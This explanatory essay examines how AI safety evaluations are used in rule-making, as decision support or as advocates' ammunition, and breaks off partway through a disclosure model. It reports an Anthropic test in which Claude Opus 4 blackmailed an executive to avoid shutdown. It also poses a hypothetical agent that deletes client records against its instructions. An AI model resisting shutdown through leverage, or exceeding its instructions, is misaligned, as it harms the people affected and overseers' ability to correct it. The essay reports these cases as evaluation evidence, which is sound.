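# Policy analysis as decision support and as ammunition: how AI safety evaluations are used in rule-making

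## Rule-making, policy analysis and AI safety evaluations

Policy analysis is the systematic study of the likely effects of a possible government action, done to inform a choice. Governments rely on it most formally in rule-making, the making of binding requirements. Strictly, a rule is a regulation that an agency writes under powers from the legislature, but the word can also cover statutes, executive orders, licensing directives and official codes. Governments have used all of these on artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers disagree about whether analysis in rule-making serves as decision support, helping undecided officials choose, or is used strategically, as ammunition for parties who have already decided. For AI, the analysis in dispute is often a safety evaluation, which is a test of what an AI system can do, or tends to do, that bears on whether it could cause harm.

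### How a US agency makes a rule

A US rule starts with a statute in which Congress gives an agency a task and the power to fill in the details, partly because agency staff know the technical subject better than legislators do. The default procedure comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), the agency first publishes a notice of the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and names the legal authority for it. Anyone may then submit written comments. Agencies typically allow at least 30 days, though a 1993 executive order recommends at least 60, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025). The agency reviews the comments, may change its proposal, and publishes the final rule with its responses. With some exceptions,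 the rule takes effect no sooner than 30 days later.

The text of the 1946 Act, in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, requires an agency to include only "a concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose. Courts later held that an agency must also answer the significant comments it receives. A court may also vacate a rule if the agency acted arbitrarily or capriciously, exceeded its statute, infringed a constitutional right or skipped a required step. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a requirement for automatic seat belts or airbags, because the agency had not explained why it dropped the airbags along with the belts. Opponents of a rule therefore have a motive to put unfavorable evidence into the record whether or not they expect it to persuade anyone, since an unanswered study gives them grounds for a lawsuit.

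Agencies may skip notice and comment for guidance documents, grants and contracts, and military and foreign affairs functions, and wherever they can show that the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The foreign affairs exception matters for AI because officials can treat control over who may use a powerful model as a question of national security.

### Where impact analysis enters

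The 1946 Act does not explicitly require cost-benefit analysis (Congressional Research Service, 2022). Presidents added that requirement through executive orders. Ronald Reagan's 1981 order set up central review of most agencies' rules in the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office, and Bill Clinton's 1993 order, still in force, kept most of that system. Agencies now send OIRA their significant rules before proposing them and again before making them final. If a rule is economically significant, which generally means an effect of $100 million a year or more, the agency must also prepare an analysis and show that the benefits justify the costs.

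This document is usually called a regulatory impact analysis. It describes what would happen without the rule, sets out alternatives, and estimates the effects of each, in money where possible. It may describe other effects in words, and may also cover who benefits and who bears the costs. OIRA staff check the quality of the analysis, send the rule to other departments for their views, and make sure that it fits the President's policy. The review usually ends within 90 days, and OIRA may extend it once by 30 days.

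The same office thus judges the analysis and serves the President. Stuart Shapiro, a former OIRA analyst who is now a dean at Rutgers University, writes in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) that when analysis ran against what a President wanted, presidential preferences "almost always won out". He criticizes an OIRA memo of October 2025 that cut the review of deregulatory actions from 90 days to 28 and listed benefits of deregulation that agencies need not quantify. In February 2025 President Trump had extended OIRA review to agencies that had historically been independent of the White House, and the White House issued instructions for complying in its *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025).

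Congress can also prevent analysis from influencing a rule. Shapiro, who interviewed 48 government analysts for an earlier book, describes in The Regulatory Review's *Better Policy Analysis Makes for a Better World* how a statute can prescribe one solution, limit the factors that analysts may consider, or leave officials too little time. Even where the law leaves room for analysis, an agency sends its analysis to OIRA with a rule that it has already drafted, so an outsider who reads both cannot tell which shaped the other.

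### Statutes, orders, licensing letters and European codes

Other kinds of requirement come with weaker duties to explain. A US legislature need not give reasons for a statute. Opponents can lobby, testify, vote and sue on constitutional grounds, but they ordinarily cannot have a statute struck down because its sponsors ignored a study.

A President has no general duty to invite or answer comments on an executive order. The most important order for AI testing is Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, published in the Federal Register. Its opening statement of purpose cites no evidence. The order requires agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. Under a closing clause, the order creates no right that a party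 could enforce against the government in court.

Licensing directives leave still less room for outsiders. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, can tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence to send a product abroad, without publishing a draft or inviting comments. A rule that is exempt from public notice can also be exempt from analysis. *Information Sharing for Purposes of Judicial Review* (2020), a Commerce Department export-control rule published in the Federal Register, stated that because the law required no notice, it required no analysis of the effects on small businesses either, and the department prepared none. The rule protects classified material that the government gives to a court reviewing an export-control action, so a judge may see evidence that the company does not. A company can appeal a licensing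 decision, but the appeal goes to the Under Secretary who heads the bureau, and under the bureau's rules it must arrive within 45 days with a full written statement.

The treaties of the European Union (EU) require its institutions to state reasons for legal acts, including legislation. A code of practice for general-purpose models supplements the EU's AI Act of 2024. Independent experts drafted the code in several rounds, with written input from companies, academics and civil society groups, but they did not owe commenters the kind of reply that a US court would enforce. Developers who choose to sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show it some other way.

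### What a safety evaluation is

A capability test measures what a system can do when someone asks it to try. Testers usually rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with checkable answers. They give every model the same tasks, count the correct answers and combine the scores. According to a listing by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model comes from a Chinese company and is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. The DeepLearning.AI article *US to evaluate upcoming models* describes how CAISI ranked it against other models on a combination of nine public benchmarks in cybersecurity, coding, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. A high cybersecurity score means that a model could be useful to an attacker, but it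 does not show whether the model would do damage on its own initiative.

Behaviour tests measure what a system tends to do when nobody has asked for harm. In 2025 the developer Anthropic put models in charge of email at an invented company. Each model could read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. A model's output varies from run to run, so the researchers repeated the scene many times and reported a rate. They had also removed most of the less harmful options, and how far such a rate holds outside the test (its external validity) is a separate question. Testers must also decide what to check. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps), told AP that a check of the final result, such as whether the agent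 booked the right flight, can miss a serious mistake along the way.

Developers run most of these tests on their own models before release and decide what to publish, but governments run some too. CAISI, which is part of NIST, leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was renamed in the autumn of 2026, and its page is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but nearly all the documents from the preceding year call it CAISI. It gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements, first with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and then, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported in May 2026, with Google, Microsoft and xAI. No statute sets out its responsibilities, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Its budget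 is $10 million a year, about an eighth of that of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. The UK government founded that institute in 2023, and it also depends on developers' cooperation for early access.

Executive Order 14409 added a classified track. The director of the National Security Agency sets the level of cyber capability at which a model falls under the order and decides which models reach it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Iris Liu argues that one official should not both write the standard and apply it, because no outside expert can then catch an error. She proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from developers, assess the standards.

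The remaining group is outside evaluators, including non-profits such as METR and private firms such as Apollo Research. They work largely by invitation. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted this work, but the companies can limit the evaluators' access or do without them, as AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* noted in November 2026.

### How results reach officials

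Publication is the most open route. Developers commonly release a long document of test results with a new model, and CAISI used to publish its own reports. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports while they carried out the new order. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to AP. However, its web page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16.

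Comments on proposed rules are also public, so anyone can see which sources they cite. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, using a language model to extract the sources cited in each. Comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. About 42 per cent of the research citations were to preprints, which had not yet passed peer review. The sample excludes very short submissions and proposals that the government never followed up, so it describes organised commenters more than the general public. Even so, the companies that hold the most test data evidently don't use comments as their main way of passing it on. Tran and colleagues point to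 industry's advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

Testimony is public too, but a committee chooses the witnesses, and nobody has to respond to what they say. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee about a six-month study of whether language models could help someone make a biological weapon, and outlined its conclusions.

Private briefings leave the least trace. When Amazon had concerns about safety issues at Anthropic, its point of contact was the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The government also increasingly shares its own results privately. The NSA's benchmarks are classified, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not released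 the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. Two former officials told AP that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials there could alter or mute findings, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. People who were not at a briefing cannot rebut it as they could a written comment, or tell whether the briefer left out inconvenient results.

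### An invented case

Suppose a company tests an AI agent that manages office files. In every run, the tester asks the agent to free up storage space, and the folder contains a note with the instruction to ask a person before deleting client records. The agent deletes records without asking in 8 of 100 runs. An agency is considering a rule that would require a person to approve each deletion.

An official who has not yet decided on the rule treats the 8 per cent error rate as one input among several. Suppose an approval costs $1 of staff time, restoring a wrongly deleted file costs $50, and approval catches every error. The rule then saves money if more than 2 in 100 deletions are wrong. With only 100 runs, the true rate under the test's conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 15 per cent, which is still above 2. But the tester built the conflict into every run. If only one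 in ten deletions in a real office involves such a conflict, the rate falls to 0.8 per cent and the rule costs more than it saves. So the official asks for data on real offices before deciding.

A supporter of regulation writes in a public comment that, at the measured rate, 80,000 of every million deletions would be unauthorised. The arithmetic is right, but the supporter omits that the tester designed each run to provoke the failure. An opponent testifies that the agent behaved correctly 92 per cent of the time in a test meant to make it fail, and that the agency should wait for a larger study. The 92 per cent figure is also accurate, but the opponent doesn't mention that a larger study under the same conditions would be unlikely to bring the failure rate below 2 per cent.

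If the agent had failed in 1 run of 1,000, the official would have had good reason to drop the rule. The supporter could still have cited 1,000 unauthorised deletions per million runs, and the opponent would have cited a 99.9 per cent success rate.

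## Two accounts of what policy analysis is for

In the invented case, the official waited for data from real offices, while the supporter and the opponent each picked whichever figure from the same test suited a conclusion they already held. Scholars have built a general account of policy analysis around each kind of behavior. Both accounts developed in the United States, in decades when the government was hiring many analysts. The number of its employees classified as economists rose from 2,221 in 1947 to 5,707 in 1987 (Nelson 1991, *Advocates for Efficiency*).

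### Analysis as help with a choice

In 1951 the political scientist Harold Lasswell set out a programme for decision support. He called for "policy sciences" that would start from a practical problem, draw on any relevant discipline, and state openly which values they served, which for him were those of democracy. The working method came largely from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that began as an Air Force project. Engineers and economists there compared weapons and bases by cost and effect, and called the work systems analysis. One of them, Edward Quade, argued in *Analysis for Public Policy Decisions* (1972) that the approach could improve decisions on many public problems if analysts changed the practices they had learned in defence work.

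The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) describes the textbook version in five steps: someone identifies a problem and sets goals, lists all the significant ways of reaching them, predicts the consequences of each, compares those consequences with the goals, and picks the closest match. This assumes a decision-maker who has the power to choose, has not yet chosen, knows the goals, and lacks information. The analyst supplies options and consequences and leaves the goals to the client. Beryl Radin's *The Evolution of the Policy Analysis Field* (1997) describes how reformers of the 1960s organised government offices around this model. They put the analysts at the top of each department and expected its senior executives to set the agenda and the staff to come from universities or research centres for a short stay.

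Few officials know their goals that well, and Henry Rowen's *Policy Analysis as Heuristic Aid* starts from this point. Rowen, a former president of RAND, described officials who have no clear idea what needs doing, lack the facts, and do not know the alternatives or their consequences. They often have no settled preferences either, because the goods in question have no market price and voters seldom send a strong signal about them. He argued that analysis is mainly valuable to such people as a heuristic that helps them work out what they want and find options nobody had considered. He ranked this above calculating the best option, and quoted Quade's remark that "a good new idea is worth a thousand evaluations".

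His example was a dispute over a proposed dam at Tocks Island on the Delaware River. Most participants may have begun with a conviction about the dam, but the inquiry identified other ways to control floods and other sources of water for New Jersey, and it clarified what recreation would be like with and without the dam. Rowen thought it more plausible that many of them had learned something than that their goals had stayed fixed and they had only filled in numbers. The example supports the claim that analysis widened the options, but Rowen admitted that he did not know how far it had affected the governors who made the decisions.

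By the late 1970s even practitioners found the record discouraging. Warren Walker (1978), in the RAND paper *Public Policy Analysis*, conceded that few studies had led to new policies. He kept the premise that analysis should support decisions and blamed the process, proposing that analysts and policymakers carry out each study as partners with clearly divided responsibilities. Partnership creates its own difficulty. As Wolf (1975) had already noted in *Research and Training in Policy Analysis*, analysts need both organisational independence and close access to information, and few institutions manage to give them both. Outside testers of AI models, who work largely at developers' invitation, face the same difficulty.

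The best evidence that policy analysis supports decisions comes from narrow, recurring questions. Under a 1974 budget law, Congress requires cost estimates for legislation. The economist Eric Hanushek (1990) observed that, when deficits are large, such an estimate can determine whether Congress considers a proposal at all, and that policymakers' staff deal with analysts at the Congressional Budget Office while a proposal is still being developed. Legislators therefore have the analysis before they decide, and it answers a question they have to answer anyway. Flood defence is similar because engineers can estimate the probability of floods and the price of dikes. *The Policy Analysis Approach to Public Decisionmaking* (Walker 1994) illustrates the method with a study of Dutch river dikes. The National Research Council gives another example, the formula that converts census results into seats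 in Congress, but considers such direct uses uncommon. It estimated that programmes required to demonstrate their effectiveness received less than 0.2 per cent of non-military discretionary spending in 2011.

### Analysis as ammunition

Charles Lindblom, a Yale economist and political scientist, doubted that officials could follow the five steps. In a 1959 essay he argued that they compare a few options that differ only slightly from current policy. Because they disagree about values, they treat agreement on a measure as the sign that it is a good one. He later described "partisan analysis", in which a participant studies a problem to persuade the others, often by showing that a measure would serve their goals too. Lindblom believed that bargaining among such partisans could coordinate policy without central control. On his view, advocates have reason to do the analysis well because the people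 they want to persuade can check the argument against their own goals.

Bargaining favours the groups that take part in it, because most programmes have beneficiaries who lobby for them, while the taxpayers who fund them are many and scattered. According to Nelson, the former federal budget director Charles Schultze argued that government economists should correct this imbalance by no longer standing outside politics and acting instead as "partisan advocates for efficiency". Nelson, himself an economist at the Interior Department, raised the difficulty that perhaps nobody can measure efficiency objectively, and that the goal may conceal the economist's own values. Carl Kaysen, another economist with government experience, had been harsher in 1968, writing that the economist in such debates functions "primarily as a propagandist of values" (quoted in Kasper, *Advising Politicians in the New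 Age of Uncertainty*).

The number of analysts also grew, which changed their work. By the mid-1970s, Radin reports, analysis offices had spread from the top of federal departments down to individual programmes. At the health department, analysts from different units argued against each other and bargained on their superiors' behalf. Interest groups, congressional committees and think tanks hired their own analysts. Radin quotes the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's explanation for the growth: "It takes one to beat one". Some specialists became so convinced of their recommendations that they began to advocate for them. Some analysts still kept the older view of their role. Staff in one policy office told a new superior that their job was to advise the Secretary, but when he questioned them further, he found that none of them had ever had direct contact with the Secretary.

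Agencies similarly used analysis to defend themselves. According to Rowen, as the Apollo programme neared its end, NASA wanted to keep its crewed programme going and looked for a problem that would justify it. Its analysts searched for tasks that people could do in space and argued that the benefits would exceed the costs.

The Harvard sociologist Carol Weiss, who studied what governments do with research, used the word "ammunition" in *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address to evaluators, who study how well public programmes work once they are running. She drew on the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who had argued that a community of officials and interests settles most questions, so evaluators should supply "information that supports negotiation" instead of trying to identify the correct decision. Weiss added that when a study offers one best answer, one side often uses it as "ammunition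 in organizational contests", or else everybody neglects it.

This did not trouble her legislators. They assumed that each side would exaggerate and its rivals would point out the errors, and they expected to find the facts somewhere in between. If anything, they were more receptive to interest groups than to academics who claimed to be impartial, because they knew what the interest groups wanted.

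In the late 1980s Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith extended the account from single advocates to advocacy coalitions. A coalition consists of legislators, agency officials, interest-group leaders, researchers and journalists who share basic beliefs about a policy field and act together for a decade or more. They defend their moral commitments and main policy goals against almost any evidence, but will revise their views on means and details. *The political use of knowledge in the policy process* (Daviter, 2015) reports Sabatier's conclusion that analysis is most likely to affect a policy where apolitical experts hold the power to decide and the issue allows straightforward scientific appraisal. Sabatier also concluded that analysis mainly affects the choice of instruments and how they are carried out. A coalition that favours AI regulation might therefore move a testing threshold because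 of new results without weakening its support for regulation. Whether this looks like decision support or ammunition depends on whether one considers only the threshold or only the goal.

Hanushek rejected what he called the cynical view, that people use research only to bolster a position or attack someone else's. He accepted that this happens but pointed to the routine use of analysis in the budget offices as evidence that it is not the norm. According to the interviews in *Congressional committees as users of analysis* (1989), committee staff used analysis primarily for political advantage but also took it seriously as a warning of problems and as guidance on particular issues. They valued it more when they trusted the source and understood its political motives.

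### Weiss's seven meanings of research use

People who mean different things by "use" can argue indefinitely about whether governments use research. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) distinguishes seven meanings.

| Meaning | How research and policy meet | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-driven | A discovery makes an application possible, and policy follows | Advances in electronics allow more television channels, and a government writes rules for them |
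| Problem-solving | Officials who agree on a goal use research to choose the means | A city times its fire engines' journeys and moves two stations |
| Interactive | Officials, researchers, journalists and interest groups pool what they know as they go | A ministry drafts a school reform with advice from teachers and from researchers whose trial is unfinished |
| Political | People who have taken a side cite research that supports it | A senator who has always opposed a dam quotes a study of its cost |
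| Tactical | The existence of research serves a purpose, whatever the findings | An agency under criticism answers that a study is under way |
| Enlightenment | Concepts spread slowly and alter how people see a problem | A minister who has never opened an economics journal proposes a charge on pollution |
| Intellectual enterprise | Research and policy both follow the ideas of the period and influence each other | Public alarm about crime brings money for crime research, and the findings feed the next campaign |

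The problem-solving meaning is decision support in its pure form, which the report calls instrumental use. Weiss thought it "wildly optimistic" to expect much of it. It would require a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, an issue that depends at least partly on information, and agreement on which information is needed. Researchers would then have to provide clear, well-supported findings that fit the choice, in time, to people who understand them, and without conflicting with strong political interests. These conditions help to explain why the cost estimate for a bill, which meets most of them, is such a good example of instrumental use and why there are few others.

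Carol Weiss believed that most social research influences policy through "enlightenment", in which ideas from research gradually shape how policymakers think. She had some reservations about this, because wrong and oversimplified ideas spread the same way as sound ones, and she suggested that the result could be "endarkenment". Both outcomes are likely with research on AI because the literature is still young.

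One study can also fit several of the seven meanings over time. A test of AI agents might begin as curiosity-driven research, reach an agency that is weighing a rule, and then be cited in testimony by a company that opposes the rule. Years later, the test might have left officials in the habit of asking how an agent behaves when its instructions conflict. Whether the government "used" the test therefore depends on which point and which officials we mean.

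### Strategic, symbolic and conceptual use

Strategic use need not be dishonest, and none of the standard definitions Daviter collects mentions falsehood. Weiss wrote in 1977 of research that supports a predetermined position, and David Whiteman wrote in 1985 that the only significant difference from other kinds of use was that the information came in after people had reached their positions. In the invented case, the supporter and the opponent both gave correct figures and misled only by omission.

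Advocates also have reasons to stay accurate. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits programmes for Congress, argued that people in a congressional setting readily detect distortions and that analysts who lose credibility find it hard to regain. But GAO was describing its own work, and detection depends on someone having the data and the motive to look.

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone went further in a 1989 book and treated argument as the proper business of policy analysis. He rejected "decisionism", the picture of a few political actors making calculated choices among clearly defined alternatives. He thought analysts resemble lawyers more than engineers because they assemble evidence into arguments for particular audiences, and that good arguments are the ones that survive criticism. He even defended reasons that officials find after making a decision. A judge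 may reach a verdict partly by intuition and then write an opinion to justify it, but the opinion still matters because other people can test it and hold the court to it later. This defence holds only if critics can see the reasons, so it applies far better to a published rule that courts will review than to an export-control letter to a single company.

Symbolic use differs from both advocacy and decision support because the user needs a study to exist but does not need it to reach a particular conclusion or inform a decision. Martha Feldman and James March, who studied organisations, observed in 1981 that organisations collect more information than they use, ask for more, and often look at it only after deciding. They attributed this to a culture that admires rational choice, in which gathering information is a way to appear competent. Weiss agreed that officials who commission studies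 and call in experts show colleagues and the public that they are good decision makers. An agency head with no opinion on a rule may order an impact analysis, file it unread and still feel protected against criticism.

Authors often blur this distinction. The National Research Council, for instance, counts as symbolic use both consulting evidence for show and using it to try to persuade others or delay action, although anyone who wants to delay action has a position to defend.

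Conceptual use, which Weiss called enlightenment, is the hardest kind to assign to either account. In the early 1960s Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the Social Security Administration, worked out the minimum adequate income for families of different sizes. Her work became the official poverty line, and officials and advocates of every persuasion have since framed their arguments around it. Hanushek thought that consistent research also sets a default policy, which goes ahead unless a strong political force opposes it, and gave free trade as an example. Neither account fits these cases well, because nobody was using a report to choose between two options or, at least at the start, to defend a fixed position.

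Daviter complicates this by arguing that concepts can also be used to gain an advantage. He separates the kind of knowledge (a concrete finding or a general concept) from its purpose (working out a good policy or gaining an advantage). He argues that rival agencies promote different descriptions of a problem because the description helps settle who has authority over it. Rowen had made a similar point about Tocks Island, which might have looked very different if officials had first defined it as a matter for the National Park Service. Similarly, a government that regards an AI model chiefly as a cyber weapon will tend to put security agencies in charge of it, while one that regards it as a consumer product will not. The agencies therefore have an interest in which description prevails, even if all their test results are sound.

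### Shulock's puzzle

In *The paradox of policy analysis*, Nancy Shulock (1999) asked why society produces so much policy analysis when it so seldom guides decisions. She compared the traditional view, that analysis exists to solve problems, with an alternative view, that it has other legitimate uses in the policy process. She predicted how legislative committees would use analysis under each view and checked the predictions against quantitative data on congressional committees from 1985 to 1994. The data supported the alternative view. Shulock concluded that analysis may serve democracy better than it serves problem-solving, and that the profession may be healthier than its would-be reformers believed.

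Shulock's answer has weak points. Data on which committees drew on analysis cannot show whether it changed any member's vote or improved a bill. Findings from ten years of one legislature may not apply to agencies, which have technical staff and must answer to courts. The alternative view is also so broad that it fits many patterns, since almost any citation counts as participation in debate. Her premise may be too strong as well. Eric Patashnik (2019), in *Can Congress Do Policy Analysis*, cites Shulock among the studies that found little independent effect of analysis on Congress, but objects that such verdicts hold Congress to an unrealistic standard.

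Less flattering explanations fit the same facts. Feldman and March can explain the surplus without assuming any benefit to democracy, because officials get blamed for deciding without information and seldom for collecting too much. Hanushek thought that contests between interested parties could produce more analysis than is efficient, as each side pays for a reply to the other. The National Research Council is more hopeful about such contests. In its view, once one side argues from evidence, its opponents find the evidence harder to ignore, and over time more of the debate involves science. Economists have since worked out formal conditions under which rival advocates inform a judge.

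### Honest brokers and issue advocates

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who worked on climate and disaster policy, shifted the question from how research is used to how researchers act. In *The Honest Broker* (2007) he described four roles, using the example of a visitor who asks where to eat in a strange town. A pure scientist would talk about nutrition in general. A science arbiter would answer factual questions, such as how far away a restaurant is. An issue advocate would recommend one restaurant, and an honest broker would describe all of them and let the visitor choose. An issue advocate tries to narrow the range of choice, while an honest broker tries to widen it or at least make it clear.

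Pielke considered advocacy a normal part of democracy but objected to stealth advocacy, in which experts claim only to report the science while pressing for one outcome. He also argued that the first two roles suffice only when people share the relevant values and uncertainty is low, as when a tornado is coming and everyone wants to survive. More facts do not settle a dispute like the one over abortion, so the expert has to choose between advocacy and brokering. Pielke thought a committee with varied views could act as an honest broker more easily than an individual, and he admired the Office of Technology Assessment, which served Congress until 1995.

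The distinction is hard to apply. Somebody has to draw up the list of options, and some are excluded early. In Rowen's account, the Army Corps of Engineers considers construction projects, so a proposal to control floods by changing prices never makes its list. Evidence can also legitimately narrow a choice. An analyst who finds and reports that four out of five options would fail has done what Pielke's advocate does, even if she had no preference when she began. The accusation of stealth therefore rests on a judgement about motives that outsiders can seldom verify.

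Rowen had a different reason for doubt. He thought a set of advocates may together do the broker's job. He conceded that "blowing the opposition out of the water" is not the noblest motive, but thought it could lead to discoveries. He judged an analysis by how it handled data, whether it made its assumptions explicit and whether others could repeat its calculations. No single study would meet all his standards, though the whole body of work on a problem might come close. He added that such a working market in analysis was uncommon. Some interests cannot pay for an analyst, and one party may hold all the data, as AI developers often do with tests of their own models.

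### Four observable differences

Researchers cannot observe officials' thinking, and the National Research Council doubts that officials themselves could sharply distinguish the ways they use knowledge. But researchers can look for evidence of whether the analysis came before the choice, whether somebody selected the results, how the parties treated unwelcome results, and whether the outcome changed.

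If policy analysis is decision support, it should begin and report while the options are still open, whereas if it is ammunition, the position should come before the study or citation. This order is hard to establish because positions are hard to date, just as it is hard to tell whether an agency's analysis or its draft rule came first. A company may oppose a rule in March and cite a study from May because earlier studies had honestly persuaded it. Weiss pointed out that some decisions never have a date, because small steps in different offices rule out the alternatives one by one. A prior commitment to a goal is also compatible with decision support, since an official who is determined to reduce a risk can still be undecided about how.

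**Selection.** An official who wants to choose well has a reason to ask for all the results, including those that count against the favoured option, while an advocate has a reason to present those that help. Everyone who summarises a 200-page document in two pages leaves something out, so it is more useful to ask whether the omissions lean in one direction. An observer can check this only with access to all the results, which is feasible for a public benchmark run on named models and often impossible for tests that a company ran privately. The design of the tests can slant even a complete set of results, as in the invented case, where the agent met a conflict in every run. Two advocates who select in opposite directions may also give an official a fuller picture than a single dull summary would.

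When a sound result goes against them, people who use analysis to decide can be expected to revise their view or at least become less confident. Strategic users can be expected to look for faults in the result, ignore it, or ask for another study. Hanushek noted that opponents of an action often call for more data and analysis to delay it. But resistance can be reasonable, since one surprising test should not overturn a large body of earlier evidence, and a hostile critic may have found a real flaw. Whether critics apply the same standard to all results is therefore a better sign of how they use analysis than the criticism itself. For example, if a supporter of an approval rule accepts 100 runs as sufficient when an agent fails eight of them, but dismisses 100 runs of another agent as far too few when it never fails, her standard depends on the result. Observers need at least two comparable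 results that point in opposite directions to see this, and in a new field they may have only one.

On the decision-support account, a different finding would have led to a different decision, whereas on the strategic account in its simplest form, it would have changed only the justification. Nobody can observe the decision that would have followed from the opposite finding, so researchers compare drafts with final texts or look across many rules, an approach with a long record in US rule-making. Even a changed outcome is ambiguous, because evidence a partisan uses as ammunition may persuade a legislator who had no view, and that legislator has then received decision support from an advocate. An unchanged outcome is ambiguous too, because a good analysis may confirm that the first plan was right. These comparisons will usually miss conceptual influence. Weiss estimated that officials might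 take five or ten years or more to respond to consistent evidence, by which time few of them could name the study that started it.

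## Models of evidence supplied by interested parties

Rowen thought that rival advocates might together do the job of an honest broker. Economists have worked out when this is true by modelling a regulator that wants to decide correctly and one or more parties that want a particular decision whatever the facts are. The parties take their positions before producing any evidence, as in the ammunition account, but the regulator is undecided, as in the decision-support account. In these models, interested parties can inform the regulator well if it can verify their results, knows how many tests they ran, and hears from opponents who can afford their own tests. If one of these conditions fails, the regulator may learn very little, even when nobody lies.

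Most of the models assume a fully rational regulator that knows what each party wants and uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs on new evidence. Little (2023), an overview of formal work on persuasion, covers only such models.

### Why silence can give a company away

Suppose a laboratory gives every AI model a certificate with a safety grade from 1 (the worst) to 5, and all five grades are equally common. The company that built the model can show the regulator the certificate or keep it private, but cannot forge it. The regulator imposes lighter conditions the higher it believes the grade to be.

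If every company kept quiet, the regulator would assume the average grade, 3. Companies with a 4 or a 5 would do better by showing their certificates, so they do. The regulator then infers that silent companies have a 3 at most and lowers its estimate for them to 2. Companies with a 3 then come forward, which lowers the estimate to 1.5, so companies with a 2 do too. Only companies with a 1 have no reason to speak, so the regulator is right to treat silence as a 1. Economists call this unravelling.

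Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, derived the result for a seller who has no competitors and will never deal with the buyer again, because such a seller has the strongest incentive to mislead. In his example, a seller may label a box of apples with a minimum number, but the label must be true. If a label promises at least six apples, the buyer concludes there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. A buyer who sees no label assumes the box is empty.

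Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for what he called a persuasion game, and mentioned a regulated firm and its regulator as one case. In his proof, a company never makes a report that leaves the regulator with a lower opinion than the facts would, because it can always reveal everything instead. A regulator who understands how companies behave will not overrate them on average. Since no company is underrated, none can be overrated either, and the regulator judges each one as it would under full disclosure.

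This reasoning implies that a law against lying makes a law compelling disclosure unnecessary. Applied to AI developers, that would be a strong conclusion, and it needs all of these assumptions:

- The company cannot lie, because the regulator can check every reported result. Hotz and Xiao describe the requirement as a way of verifying disclosures at negligible cost.
- Reporting is free and the regulator can understand the report. Grossman pointed out that a doctor who wanted to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers might first have to give the patient four years of medical school.
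- The regulator knows that the company has results. Suppose half of the companies in the example never had their models graded. Companies with a 1 or a 2 can then hide among them, and the regulator's best estimate for a silent company is about 2.6.
- The regulator can tell whether the company has left anything out. Milgrom assumed that the listener could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".
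- Everyone agrees on which results are better, and the company always gains from a higher opinion of its product.
- The regulator draws the inference and acts on it. A US agency may find this hard if a court can vacate its rule as arbitrary and the agency's main evidence is that a company said nothing.

An official who has already decided would also break the chain. Milgrom noted that his game has another equilibrium, in which the listener resolves to ignore every report and the speaker therefore says nothing useful. He set it aside because ignoring precise information relevant to one's own decision seemed unreasonable. Under the ammunition account, however, some officials would do that.

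Grossman also considered products whose quality is too costly to describe or check. Buyers can still see whether a car breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns. Rational buyers are suspicious of a seller who offers less than a full warranty. An AI developer could similarly accept full liability for a specified kind of accident. This would work only for accidents that people can trace to the model and that the developer can afford to pay for.

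### One pass from five tries

Milgrom also considered a listener who can absorb only some of the results. If a company has ten results and may report three, it reports the three best. A regulator that knows there were ten assumes that the other seven are no better than the worst of those three. This assumption is correct, but the regulator knows less than it would with all ten.

A numerical example shows how much that knowledge matters. Suppose half of all models are dangerous, and a given test is passed by 40 per cent of dangerous models and 90 per cent of safe ones. Out of 100 dangerous and 100 safe models, 130 pass, and 40 of those, or about 31 per cent, are dangerous. If a company runs the test once and would have reported either result, a pass lowers the chance that its model is dangerous from 50 per cent to about 31.

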